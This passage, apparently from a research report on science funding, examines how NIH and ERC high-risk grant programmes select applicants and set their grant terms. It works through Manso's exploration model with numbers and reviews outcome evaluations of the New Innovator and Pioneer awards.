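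These limits affect the choice of project as well as the workload. An applicant whose unusual proposal earns a C loses two of her ten years, whereas a safer proposal might have earned a B or better. By contrast, unsuccessful applicants for NIH's high-risk awards can try again the next year if they are still eligible, but they must submit the proposal as new and not mention the earlier attempt.

### What averaging does to disagreement

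When a funder can support only one proposal in twenty, the way it combines reviewers' marks matters a great deal. NIH averages panel members' scores, and on its scale 1 is the best mark. Suppose three reviewers read two proposals:

- Proposal A receives 2, 2 and 2, for an average of 2.0.
- Proposal B receives 1, 1 and 6, for an average of 2.67.

A wins, although two of the three reviewers rated B outstanding and none rated A outstanding. If the median (the middle mark) were used, B would win by 1 to 2.

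Averaging gives the gap between 1 and 2 the same weight as the gap between 5 and 6, which makes little sense if a few projects produce most of the benefit. Suppose a project that deserves a 1 is worth 100 units, a 2 is worth 20, and a 6 is worth nothing. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, A has an expected value of 20 and B about 67. These values are invented, but the ranking reverses whenever outstanding projects are worth enough more than good ones.

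The third reviewer may also have found a fatal flaw that the other two missed. In that case proposal B is worth nothing, and it was right to reject it on its average score. Disagreement is a reason to find out why the reviewers differ, through a discussion or an interview, because an average score doesn't show their reasons.

### Inside the early Pioneer competitions

*FY 2004 – 2008 NIH Director's Pioneer Award Process Evaluation* (Lal, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2010) examined how NIH handled such disagreements in the award's first five years. NIH commissioned the study from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre. The evaluators had access to NIH's records, surveyed candidates and interviewed reviewers.

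From 2005, three reviewers, two from the applicant's field and one from outside it, scored each application from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. They worked alone and did not have to agree. Each reviewer also gave a "top 4" vote to exactly four applications, to register enthusiasm that an average might hide. NIH staff used the scores and votes to choose 20 to 25 people a year for interview. A panel then sorted the interviewees into three tiers, and NIH's director and his advisory committee made the final choice.

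Reviewers often disagreed sharply. One application received both a 5 and a 1. The reviewer who gave the 5 called it "the most original proposal I saw" and thought the applicant was well placed to carry it out, while the other thought the project could not achieve its aims. NIH had deliberately left terms such as "pioneering" open to interpretation, and reviewers looked for different things. A third of those interviewed gave most weight to the investigator and a quarter to the scientific problem, while nearly a third weighed all the criteria equally.

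The top 4 votes helped applicants with broad support much more than those with a single champion. The table adds up figures from Lal and colleagues for applicants in 2005–2008 who had at least one vote and an average mark of about 3.3 or more.

| Top 4 votes from three reviewers | Applicants | Invited to interview | Share invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 320 | 9 | 3% |
| Two | 183 | 56 | 31% |
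| Three | 44 | 29 | 66% |

Applicants with more votes usually had better marks too, which explains part of the gap in invitation rates. But among those with an average mark of 4.3, NIH invited 3 of 42 with one vote and 17 of 61 with two. Staff also considered existing funding and the mix of candidates, but a proposal that only one of its three reviewers voted for had almost no chance.

The interview panel's judgement had more influence. Of the 42 people it placed in the top tier, 36 won awards, compared with 24 of 34 in the middle tier and 3 of 41 in the bottom tier. The three bottom-tier awards came in 2005 and 2006, when individual NIH institutes paid part of the cost of awards and some backed projects that suited their own missions. One panelist was so discouraged by such a decision that he or she refused to take part again.

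Senior applicants fared worse than critics of peer review might expect. About half of all candidates were more than 20 years past their first doctorate, compared with 30 per cent of winners. Early- and mid-career applicants also received slightly higher average marks than senior ones. Nevertheless, the share of candidates within ten years of their doctorate fell from 22 per cent in 2004 to about 10 per cent in 2007 and 2008. The New Innovator Award, which began in 2007, may have drawn some of them away, but the share was already falling.

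Opinions differed on whether the awards went to pioneers. Most of the designers and advisers interviewed thought that NIH was mainly funding excellent researchers at the top of the usual hierarchy, rather than outsiders who took risks and often failed. Two-fifths of the reviewers asked said that most applications resembled those for ordinary NIH grants. Yet 83 per cent of the winners surveyed thought that other funders were unlikely to support their projects. Winners have a reason to see their own work as exceptional, and nobody tested their view by submitting the same proposals to an ordinary panel.

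### Do reviewers mark novelty down?

The Pioneer records show how reviewers disagreed, but they cannot show whether unusual ideas received lower marks because they were unusual. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this in a real competition for seed grants at a leading US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, hid the names of applicants and reviewers from each other, and collected 2,130 evaluations. They measured each proposal's novelty by checking whether pairs of its keywords had appeared together in earlier research.

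When reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, they gave lower marks to highly novel proposals and to those closer to their own expertise. The finding about expertise is convincing because random assignment meant that specialists did not end up with a weaker set of proposals. The finding about novelty is less certain because novelty itself cannot be randomly assigned, and the most novel proposals may also have been worse in ways the researchers could not measure. The experiment did not follow the proposals after they were marked, so it could not show whether reviewers had turned down good science. ERC panels have similarly been less likely to select early-career applicants with novel publication records.

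If specialists are harsher, the mix of reviewers matters as well as the rules for combining their scores. NIH included one outsider among the three Pioneer reviewers because it reasoned that a non-expert should be able to recognize a pioneering idea, and it has generalists conduct the second phase of New Innovator review. But specialists may be harsher because they notice more. One Pioneer reviewer told Lal and colleagues that a proposal from outside the reviewer's own specialty could look pioneering but have no substance.

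### Proposed remedies

One proposal is for reviewers to estimate separately how valuable a project would be if it worked and how likely it is to work, so that a low chance of success would not automatically lower the overall mark. The funder could then deliberately choose projects with a small chance of a large benefit. But reviewers would have to distinguish a 5 per cent chance from a 15 per cent one, which changes the expected value threefold, and applicants would have an incentive to exaggerate the benefit.

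From 2005, reviewers for NIH's Pioneer Award gave a separate mark for "suitability", which covered whether a project was risky and potentially important enough to need this award instead of an ordinary grant. Lal and colleagues found that the marks for each criterion correlated highly with the overall score, and only 4 per cent of the reviewers interviewed considered suitability the most important criterion. Reviewers seem to have formed a general opinion of an application and marked everything accordingly. This was an imperfect test of whether reviewers can judge risk separately, because the suitability mark combined risk with impact and reviewers still gave an overall score. A funder that wants separate judgements may need to collect them from different people.

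Another remedy lets each reviewer force a proposal through. Denmark's Villum Foundation uses a version of this in its Villum Experiment programme, where reviewers do not know who the applicants are and each can play a trump card for one favorite. Proposal B in the earlier example would then get through if either of its two admirers played their trump card for it.

The obvious objections to letting one reviewer commit public money are favoritism and error. Hiding applicants' names reduces the risk of favoritism, though a specialist can often guess who wrote a proposal. A funder also could not afford every proposal that one reviewer rated highly. In 2008, 169 Pioneer applicants received at least one top mark but did not reach the interview, and there were only 16 awards that year. A funder would have to ration this power, or use it to guarantee an interview instead of a grant.

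The same competition offers some support for keeping endorsements scarce. That year NIH let reviewers name any number of "ideal candidates", and they used the label sparingly. Of the 80 applicants with exactly one such vote, 12 reached the interview and 8 won, making up half of that year's winners. A single strong endorsement could lead to an award if the applicant then persuaded the interview panel. But about a third of the reviewers interviewed said they did not understand the label or feel comfortable using it, so the votes did not all mean the same thing.

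A partial lottery goes further by not ranking the best proposals. In *Research Funding: The Case for a Modified Lottery*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed that reviewers remove the weak applications and that funders choose among the rest at random. They argued that reviewers can recognize poor proposals but cannot reliably order the good ones, so a fine ranking adds work and bias but not accuracy. Critics answer that a draw discards the information reviewers do have, and that scientists and taxpayers may not accept it.

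The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a random draw since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants and found that 63 per cent supported random allocation for these grants, compared with 40 per cent for other kinds. Most said the draw had not changed how long they spent on their applications, although supporters had hoped it would save effort. The survey cannot show whether the draw led to bolder science.

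A lottery also doesn't help unusual proposals that never enter it. If the funder admits only proposals with an average mark of 2.5 or better, proposal A enters the draw but proposal B, at 2.67, does not. To help B, the funder would have to admit proposals by another measure, such as the median mark or a single reviewer's endorsement.

Random allocation allows a grant's effect to be measured more reliably than any form of expert selection does. Because winners are chosen by chance, any large and lasting difference between them and the losers probably results from the grant. Researchers need not match winners with similar losers or rely on applicants close to a funding line. The ERC could produce enough cases for this comparison in a single call by drawing lots among a few hundred applicants around its funding line.

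## How the length and terms of a grant affect risk-taking

A panel can pick a bold proposal and still fund cautious research, because the winner chooses her experiments after the money arrives. She has to consider how long the money will last and what will happen to her laboratory if the experiments fail. The New Innovator Award, the Pioneer Award and the ERC Starting Grant can all run for five years, but so can an ordinary R01. The high-risk awards differ from an R01 mainly in their other terms, some of which encourage risk less than NIH's descriptions suggest.

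### What the grants offer

| Term | New Innovator Award | Pioneer Award | ERC Starting Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $475,000 a year, plus overheads | $700,000 a year, plus overheads | Usually up to €1.5 million in total, including overheads |
| Length | Five years | Five years | Up to five years |
| Scientist's time | At least 25% of research time | At least 51% of research time for three years, then 33% and 25% | At least 50% of working time |
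| Change of direction | Encouraged | Encouraged, but a change of scope needs approval | Possible, but major changes need the ERC's agreement |
| Payment | Yearly, after a progress check | Yearly, after a progress check | An advance, then instalments after reports |
| Renewable? | No | No | No |

Overheads are the host institution's costs for buildings and administration. NIH pays them on top of the sums in the table. The ERC's maximum includes them, at a quarter of direct costs, which leaves €1.2 million for the research itself, or €240,000 a year. The ERC adds money in some cases, such as when a researcher moves to Europe or buys major equipment. The Early Independence Award offered $250,000 a year in direct costs in fiscal 2025, according to NIH's *Concept Clearance of Common Fund High-Risk, High-Reward Research Program NOFOs* (2025).

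The share of research time a grant requires affects how much a scientist stakes on one idea. A New Innovator can spend three-quarters of her research time on other projects, so she can keep a safer line of work going in case the bold one fails. A Pioneer must give the new project most of her research time for three years, so she has to cut back if existing commitments already take up half of it. The Pioneer rule makes it harder to treat the award as extra money for an existing programme, but it also leaves the winner with less to fall back on.

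Pioneers face tighter rules on changing direction than NIH's promise of "unusual flexibility" suggests. NIH's *Award Management*, a guide for winners, advises a scientist who reaches a dead end to talk to her programme officer, and requires formal approval for any change in the scope of the research. Changes that may need approval include using a new technology, moving from one disease to another and buying equipment costing more than $25,000. As long as the scope stays the same, she can move money within the budget and carry unspent funds into the next year without asking. A Pioneer application contains no detailed plan, so a winner has less to depart from, but her freedom still depends partly on how readily officials agree to changes.

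She also depends on her university, which must give up a Pioneer Award before she can take it to a new institution. If the university refuses, NIH must terminate the grant. The latest calls for both awards also let NIH end a grant that no longer serves the agency's priorities, even if the research is going well.

### How NIH pays New Innovators

NIH now pays for the New Innovator Award one year at a time. According to *After Submission*, its guide for applicants, NIH issues a new notice of award each year, depending on progress and available funds. The budget in the call for applications is consistent with this. NIH expects to spend about $23 million on about 30 awards in fiscal 2027, or roughly $767,000 each. That would cover one year's direct costs of $475,000 plus overheads, but not five years' direct costs of $2.375 million. The same call still contains reporting instructions for awards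 funded several years at a time, but these are probably left over from an earlier arrangement.

The arrangement has changed twice since 2020:

| Date | Direct costs over five years | How NIH paid |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | $1.5 million | All in the first year |
| Fiscal 2022 | Up to $1.5 million | Up to $900,000 for three years, then up to $600,000 for two |
| Fiscal 2027 | Up to $2.375 million | One year at a time |

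Under the fiscal 2022 terms, NIH required a progress report in the third year before it released the rest of the money. In April 2025, NIH still listed the award at $300,000 a year, paid several years at a time. By November, it had raised the award to $475,000 a year.

Winners get 58 per cent more money for research than in 2020, but NIH commits it for one year at a time instead of five. In 2025, by contrast, NIH began paying for more of its ordinary project grants in full at the start. A programme officer can accept a well-run experiment that failed as a year's progress, so yearly payment need not discourage risk if winners trust that this will happen. A winner who doubts it has reason to choose a project that will produce something quickly.

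### Manso's model

*Motivating Innovation*, by the economist Gustavo Manso (2011), presents a formal model of this problem. The paper is mainly about managers and entrepreneurs, but scientists face a similar choice. Someone works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. She can use a known method, whose chance of success she knows, or try a new one, whose chance she can learn only by using it. The new method looks worse at first, but if it succeeds on the first attempt, she then expects it to do better than the known method.

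She has two sensible plans. She can use the known method in both periods, which Manso calls exploitation. Or she can try the new method, keep it if it succeeds and return to the known one if it fails, which he calls exploration. Exploration lowers her expected results in the first period, because the new method looks worse, but she may find a better method to use in the second.

Let *p* be the known method's chance of success, *q* the new method's chance in the first year, and *r* its chance in later years if the first attempt succeeds. Over *n* years, exploration produces at least as many expected successes when:

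q × (r − p) × (n − 1) ≥ p − q

The left-hand side is the expected gain after the first year, which is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, times the improvement in each later year, times the number of later years. The right-hand side is the first-year sacrifice. For two years, this is equivalent to Manso's condition. Manso also notes that people will sacrifice more at the start when the horizon is longer, because they have longer to benefit from what they learn. A grant of a few months, like some that alignment funders give to individuals, leaves almost no time to use what was learned.

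### An example with numbers

Suppose a scientist's known method succeeds half the time each year. A new method is good with probability 0.3, in which case it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is poor and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Its chance of success in the first year is:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

If it succeeds, the probability that it is good rises from 30 to 79 per cent, and its expected chance of success in each later year rises to about 0.735. If it fails, she returns to the known method. Her expected successes in each later year are therefore:

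0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.58

With the known method, she could expect 0.5 successes a year. If she tries the new method, she can expect 0.16 fewer successes in the first year and 0.08 more in each later year, so she breaks even after three years. The table compares the two plans under four sets of terms.

| Grant terms | Expected successes, known method | Expected successes, trying the new method |
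|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Five years | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Five years, but funding ends after a failed first year | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Five years, but funding ends after three years without a success | 2.38 | 2.50 |

The new method is the better choice under a five-year grant, but a check after one year makes the known method better. The new method fails in its first year 66 per cent of the time and the known method only 50 per cent, so a scientist who explores is more likely to fail the check. The check also removes the chance to go back to the known method after a failure, which was the main protection that made exploring worthwhile. With these numbers a longer grant would not help, because the known method stays 0.16 ahead however many years follow the check. Moving the check to the end of the third year does help, because a scientist whose new method failed in the first year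 then has two years to succeed with the known one.

The early check also gives the scientist and the funder different incentives. When the funder stops a grant, it can give the money to another scientist, who might use the known method and succeed half the time. In that case, the funder can expect 2.66 successes if the first scientist tries the new method and 2.50 if she uses the known one, so it would prefer that she try the new method. But any successes after a termination belong to the other scientist. She can expect 1.34 successes of her own with the new method and 1.50 with the known one, so she chooses the known one.

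The example counts every success equally, and the result depends on this assumption. If a success with the new method were worth 12 per cent more than one with the known method, exploring would be the better choice even with the check after one year. The largest rewards in science go to people who find something new. But a scientist who needs a paper to keep her grant may care more about having any success at all, and closing her laboratory may be worse for her than losing the successes counted in the table.

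### Why funders do not simply forgive every failure

A funder usually cannot tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the scientist did little work. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models this problem. Rewarding only success encourages effort but discourages risk, while paying the same whatever happens protects both scientists who take risks and those who do little work.

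In Manso's model, a worker can try a new method, use the known one, or do nothing. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes her toward the known method, so it can either increase or reduce exploration. The best contract for exploration combines tolerance of early failure with a reward for later success, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

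He also found that prompt feedback on performance is essential for exploration, because it helps people decide whether to continue with the new method. A yearly progress review can therefore help a scientist doing risky work, as long as a bad year does not end her funding.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, Ederer and Manso tested these ideas in a laboratory, where participants ran a simulated business and could either adjust a known strategy or look for a better one. Participants whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success innovated more and performed better than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. For grants, the fixed-wage result suggests that security alone is not enough to encourage risk-taking. The threat of termination also reduced exploration. These findings may not carry over to biology, because running a simulated business is very different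 from doing research and the participants were not risking their careers.

### Evidence from HHMI investigators

The best-known evidence from working scientists concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which appoints people instead of funding specified projects. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists funded by NIH. HHMI appointed investigators for five years at a time, gave them wide freedom to experiment and tolerated early failure. The economists described NIH grants as having short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and renewal rules that punished failure.

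The economists followed the work of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 through 2006. They compared these scientists with nearly 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. To make the groups more alike, they estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record and gave more weight to prize winners with a higher chance, a method called propensity-score weighting. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' output changed.

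Azoulay and colleagues estimated that, after their appointment, HHMI investigators published 39 per cent more papers than they would have under NIH terms, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more flops, defined as papers that attracted fewer citations, after allowing for age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The direction of their research also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new subjects.

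The economists treated the extra flops as a sign of riskier work, since scientists who had simply become better at research should have produced fewer. But total output grew by about as much as the number of flops, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. A larger laboratory doing the same kind of research could have produced that pattern. The increase in top papers is harder to explain by size alone, because the share of papers that reached the top 1 per cent rose by about two-fifths. The evidence that HHMI funding led to more outstanding work is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led to more failures.

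Azoulay attributed the results to the terms of the funding. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," he told MIT News. The study cannot isolate the effect of those terms, because an HHMI appointment also brought generous funding and prestige, which helps attract good students and collaborators. As in any matched comparison, the panels may also have noticed promise that earlier records did not show.

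The findings also may not apply to newcomers, because HHMI investigators were established scientists with laboratories and strong reputations. A scientist opening her first laboratory may need tolerance of failure more, because she has no earlier successes to fall back on. But she may respond to it less if her university will soon decide whether to give her a permanent post, since her early results will count in that decision however patient her funder is.

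### Awards that cannot be renewed

HHMI could renew an appointment, so its investigators had a reason to aim for long-term success. A New Innovator or Pioneer Award ends after five years no matter how well the research has gone, and the winner must apply for her next grant through an ordinary competition.

A scientist who needs another grant must apply before her current one ends, which shortens the period in which she can risk failure. Suppose Ana, the scientist from the earlier example, wins a New Innovator Award that runs from September 2027 to August 2032. An R01 takes roughly nine months from application to first payment, so she must apply by late 2031 to avoid a gap in funding. Only about a fifth of established applicants won a new R01-equivalent grant in 2025, so she would be prudent to first apply a year earlier, leaving time for a second attempt. In late 2030 she will have had the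 award for little more than three years, and in the worked example the new method had only broken even at three years.

When a New Innovator Award recipient applies for her next grant, she is no longer an early-stage investigator, because the award counts as a substantial NIH grant. Reviewers will assess the feasibility of her new project in the usual way, and her results from the award will serve as preliminary data. If the bold idea failed, she may have few results to offer. The award therefore postpones her need for preliminary data by only a few years.

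In the latest Pioneer call, NIH says it lowers the required share of research time in the fourth and fifth years to help winners move to other funding. New Innovators need to commit only a quarter of their research time, so they can develop a second project throughout the award. Both rules make the end of the grant easier to manage, but they do so by letting scientists spend time on work other than the high-risk project. In Europe, a Starting Grant holder can later compete for a Consolidator Grant but is not guaranteed to win one.

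The argument for refusing renewals is that renewing grants would leave less money for newcomers. If NIH makes 30 five-year New Innovator awards a year, it supports 150 people at a time. If it renewed half of the awards for another five years and still supported 150 people, it could make only 20 new awards a year. Giving every winner a sixth year at half the usual amount would cost less. On the same budget, NIH could make about 27 new awards a year, and each winner would have another year to find new funding.

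## What the NIH evaluations of New Innovator and Pioneer awards found

NIH commissioned outcome evaluations of both awards from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which had earlier studied how NIH chose Pioneers. The evaluators compared winners with R01 holders and with finalists whom NIH did not fund. In both evaluations, experts considered the winners' research bolder than that of similar R01 holders, and the winners published it in more prestigious journals. It is much harder to tell whether the awards caused these differences, because the New Innovators were already ahead before they won, and a Pioneer Award was worth about twice as much as the R01s in the closest comparison.

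### The New Innovators and their comparison groups

*An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award Program* (Mary Tinkle and colleagues, 2016) covers all 115 scientists who won the award between 2007 and 2009. Each received $1.5 million for five years of research, about as much as a five-year R01, and NIH paid the whole sum at the start. The evaluators tried to match each winner with an early-stage investigator who had won a first R01 in the same year, had the same gender, type of degree and type of institution, and was as similar as possible in research subject and number of earlier papers. They compared subjects using software that sorted grant abstracts into 90 topics, based on which words tended to occur together.

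The evaluators did not match scientists on the prestige of the university where they had trained or on how often other researchers had cited their papers, both of which a review panel can see. They wanted to include prestige, but the rankings they tried did not cover more than a quarter of the institutions. They did match on how many papers each scientist had published.

A companion report, *An Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award Program Finalists* (Tinkle et al., 2016), compared the same winners with 120 finalists who had scored well but did not receive the award. The evaluators excluded finalists who won the award at a later attempt, which probably removed some of the strongest.

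### Bolder work in fewer papers

The evaluators asked winners and R01 holders to rate statements about their own research from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They measured the difference between the groups with an effect size, r, for which 0.1 conventionally counts as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. New Innovators averaged 1.02 on whether the work departed significantly from their previous research, compared with 0.05 for R01 holders (r = 0.41). On whether it differed from what NIH typically funds, the averages were 1.59 and −0.26 (r = 0.68). The difference was smaller on whether the work was at odds with prevailing thinking (r = 0.24), and the groups did not differ significantly on whether they had needed new techniques or equipment.

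These self-ratings are weak evidence. Only 49 New Innovators (43 per cent) and 42 R01 holders (37 per cent) answered the survey. Both members responded in 19 of the 115 pairs, so the evaluators had to compare the groups as a whole. Respondents were similar to the full groups in gender, type of degree and number of earlier papers, but people whose projects had gone well may have been more willing to reply. New Innovators had also won their awards by arguing that their research was bold and unsuited to an ordinary grant, so few were likely to describe it later as routine.

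Interviews with 15 people from each group provide some evidence that does not depend on self-rating. Six of the New Innovators had applied unsuccessfully for an R01 with a similar proposal. This is consistent with the complaint that ordinary review turns away high-risk work, but most R01 applications fail, so it does not show that these six proposals were rejected because they were risky.

Tinkle and colleagues also asked 246 outside scientists with at least ten years of R01 funding to review the respondents' work, and 78 took part. Each reviewed about three survey respondents, usually by reading three papers that the respondent had chosen, without knowing the names or which grant had paid for the research. On the same scale from −2 to 2, they rated the New Innovators' work as more innovative than R01-funded work (1.15 against 0.85) and more likely to introduce radically different tools (0.98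 against 0.40). They rated it slightly less rigorous (1.34 against 1.43), which the evaluators thought might reflect the more incremental nature of R01 research. The reviewers saw no significant difference in whether the work was at odds with prevailing thinking, although the New Innovators' ratings of their own work had indicated one.

The evaluators treated even the small gap in rigor as statistically significant, which probably overstates the precision of the ratings. The reviewers made about 230 assessments. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a gap between the groups would have to be at least about 0.26 points to be distinguishable from chance. Only the gaps in innovation and tools are that large. The reviewers also saw only work that respondents had selected as their best, so the ratings indicate how unusual the successful research was, but not how often projects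 failed.

The publication data cover all 230 scientists, whether or not they answered the survey. The table shows medians for papers that listed the grant as a source of funding.

| Papers from the grant | New Innovators | Matched R01 holders | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 12 | 14 | −0.15 |
| Average time from award to publication | 4.1 years | 3.7 years | 0.26 |
| Citations per paper | 26.4 | 20.4 | 0.18 |
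| Citations adjusted for field | 2.05 | 1.57 | 0.23 |
| Journal rank | 4.75 | 2.79 | 0.35 |
| h-index | 8 | 8 | Not significant |

The h-index is the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. It was the same for both groups, perhaps because New Innovators' higher citation rate made up for their smaller number of papers. New Innovators were slower to publish than R01 holders, who had begun with preliminary data, some of which may have been almost ready for publication. Eight of the 15 New Innovators interviewed said that risky work or the need to develop new methods had delayed their early results. Later papers have less time to collect citations, so the table probably understates the New Innovators' citation lead slightly.

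On the field-adjusted measure, the typical New Innovator's papers ranked at about the 76th percentile of NIH-funded papers, and the typical matched R01 holder's at the 67th. The gap is modest, and ordinary R01s also supported well-cited work.

### Tenure and later grants

To see how winners fared in later competitions, the evaluators checked NIH's records for up to eight years after the award or, for finalists, after the unsuccessful application.

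| Share who later won | New Innovators | Matched R01 holders | Finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new R01 | 60% | 37% | 56% |
| An R01 renewal | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| Either of these | 62% | 50% | 60% |
| A Pioneer Award (DP1) | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Any new NIH grant | 76% | 57% | 73% |

The comparison between New Innovators and R01 holders depends on whether renewals are counted, because R01 holders can renew their grants and New Innovators cannot. New Innovators were far more successful when only new R01s were counted, but when Tinkle and colleagues included renewals, the gap narrowed to 12 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. New Innovators also applied more often, averaging 5.8 R01 applications each against 4.3 for R01 holders. Their success rate per application was 20.5 per cent, compared with 17.9 per cent for R01 holders, which was not a significant difference either.

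Finalists who did not receive the award later won R01s almost as often as the winners did. With groups this small, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction, so the award may have helped or hurt somewhat. But the figures are evidence against a large effect.

Of the 115 New Innovators, 44 later applied for a Pioneer Award, another high-risk grant, and 8 won. Of the R01 holders, 6 applied and none won. During the period, 38 per cent of New Innovators won neither a new R01 nor a renewal.

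The survey found no significant difference in tenure between New Innovators and R01 holders, but the comparison included only 70 people. Among respondents at institutions that grant tenure, 13 New Innovators and 5 R01 holders did not yet have it, and 9 of those 13 New Innovators had already applied. The evaluators calculated that the test had a power of 0.45, which means it would miss a real difference of the observed size more than half the time.

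In the interviews, three New Innovators said they had struggled to convince tenure committees that the award was equivalent to an R01. Five said that slow publication had made it harder to win further funding, and three had proposed more conservative projects or run a safe line of work alongside the bold one. One felt that "a lot of review committees were waiting for the [New Innovator] award to expire". The evaluators deliberately interviewed people who had not yet received tenure, so these problems are probably less common among winners as a whole. Still, they are the problems one would expect from a nonrenewable award. Of the 12 New Innovators who suggested changes, seven wanted extra time to finish without extra money, and four wanted a chance to compete for renewal.

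### Did the award raise the impact of winners' research?

The evaluators could not answer this question from the grant-funded papers alone, because there were no such papers from before the award to compare them with. They therefore also collected everything the scientists had published, on any funding, and divided it at one year after the award decision, because papers published within the first year usually report earlier work. The table shows their results, which they calculated in logarithms, as percentages.

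| Winners' lead | Over R01 holders, before | Over R01 holders, after | Over finalists, before | Over finalists, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per paper | 51% | 11%, not significant | 40% | 7%, not significant |
| Journal rank | 36% | About the same | 16% | About the same |
| h-index | Not significant | Not significant | 12%, not significant | −25% |

The figures for journal rank are averages over both periods, because the lead did not change significantly.

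New Innovators' earlier papers had drawn about 51 per cent more citations each than those of their R01 counterparts, while their papers from the grants drew only about 30 per cent more. The two figures come from different sets of papers and different kinds of average, but the earlier lead is more than large enough to account for the later one. The evaluators had matched the winners with R01 holders who had published as much, but the R01 holders' work had been less influential.

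A difference-in-differences calculation makes the award look worse still. The winners' lead over R01 holders in the logarithm of citations per paper was 0.412 before the award and 0.103 afterwards:

0.103 − 0.412 = −0.309

New Innovators' citations per paper thus fell by about 27 per cent relative to the R01 holders and, by the same calculation, by about 24 per cent relative to the finalists. Both changes were statistically significant.

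Winners would probably have fallen back toward the average with or without the award, so their later results do not show that it damaged their research. Panels tend to choose people who have recently had an unusual success, and success depends partly on luck. Unusual research may also take longer to gain recognition, and Tinkle and colleagues observed scientists whose grants had ended only one to three years earlier. The later estimates are also imprecise. For papers after the award, the data are consistent with anything from 6 per cent fewer citations than the R01 holders to 31 per cent more.

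New Innovators' lead in journal rank lasted, but it predates the award. Winning may have helped them keep it, since all the groups published in somewhat lower-ranked journals over time, but there is no sign that the award widened the gap. Journal rank also reflects editors' judgement, and editors may favor authors who trained in famous laboratories. The evaluators could not match the groups on that training.

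For work published after the award decision, the finalists' h-index was about a third higher than the winners', even though the two groups had similar numbers of papers and citations per paper. The winners' citations may have been concentrated in fewer papers. A data error is also possible, because the companion report contradicts itself on another measure. Tinkle and colleagues report in the main analysis that winners published in a much wider range of subjects than finalists, but in the summary they report no difference. The h-index result needs to be checked before it is used as evidence against the award.

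Tinkle and colleagues say that their evaluation does not show that the award caused the differences they found. They conclude that NIH succeeded in attracting and funding early-career scientists who do innovative, high-risk research, and the evidence fits that narrower claim reasonably well. Selecting such scientists is part of the award's purpose if NIH mainly wanted to find them and pay for their projects. But to learn whether the award changes what young scientists choose to work on, NIH needs to know what the same people would have done with an R01.

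NIH could get closer to an answer using records it already has. The evaluators compared all the winners with all the finalists, although the winners had scored better in review. A regression discontinuity would remove much of that difference but leave far fewer people to study. At the current rate of about 30 awards a year, NIH would need four years to assemble another group of 115 winners.

Seven of the 15 New Innovators interviewed valued being able to use their money flexibly, and all of it was available from the first day. NIH now pays the award one year at a time, so the 2007–2009 results may not apply to current winners.

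### Pioneers and the size of their awards

The Pioneer evaluation has a similar problem with selection and another with money. In *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award (NDPA) Program*, Lal, Wilson and colleagues (2012) studied the 35 scientists who won between 2004 and 2006, asking whether their research had unusually high impact and whether their approaches were highly innovative. The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute counted papers published up to the end of 2011, when the last of these five-year awards was ending.

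Anderson (2013), in *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program*, summarized the results for NIH, where he directed the division responsible for strategic initiatives. Each Pioneer received $500,000 a year for five years, so the 35 awards cost $87.5 million. The evaluators compared them with four groups:

- 35 R01s in similar fields, held by scientists with similar backgrounds at similar institutions
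- 30 randomly chosen sets of R01s, each costing about as much in total as the Pioneer awards
- 39 HHMI investigators from the 2005 competition
- Pioneer finalists whom NIH did not fund

The evaluators analyzed more than 20,000 publications. They also recruited 94 experts, who carried out more than 1,500 reviews of the scientists' most important papers without seeing which scheme had funded them.

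| Measure | Pioneers compared with matched R01s | Pioneers compared with HHMI investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | More per grant, same per dollar | Fewer in total, about the same per dollar |
| Total citations | No significant difference per scientist | Fewer in total, about the same per dollar |
| Journal rank | Higher | Lower |
| h-index | Higher for papers from the grant | About the same |
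| Experts' ratings of impact and innovation | Higher | Similar |

The Pioneers did better than the matched R01 holders on most measures of work from the grant. But the 35 R01s together cost about half as much as the Pioneer awards, and the Pioneers' lead in number of papers disappeared when the evaluators divided by cost. The evaluators did not adjust the experts' ratings or the h-index for cost, and both are likely to be higher for larger grants. Each expert rating covered up to five of a scientist's most important papers, and a laboratory that publishes more has more to choose from. If one paper in 20 is outstanding, whatever the source of funding, a grant that yields 20 papers has a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one outstanding paper, and a grant that yields 40 has an 87 per cent chance.

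The R01 holders could also raise money elsewhere. When the evaluators counted everything the scientists had published since the award, regardless of funding source, Pioneers did not differ significantly from matched R01 holders in number of papers, total citations or h-index. The Pioneers still published in higher-ranked journals.

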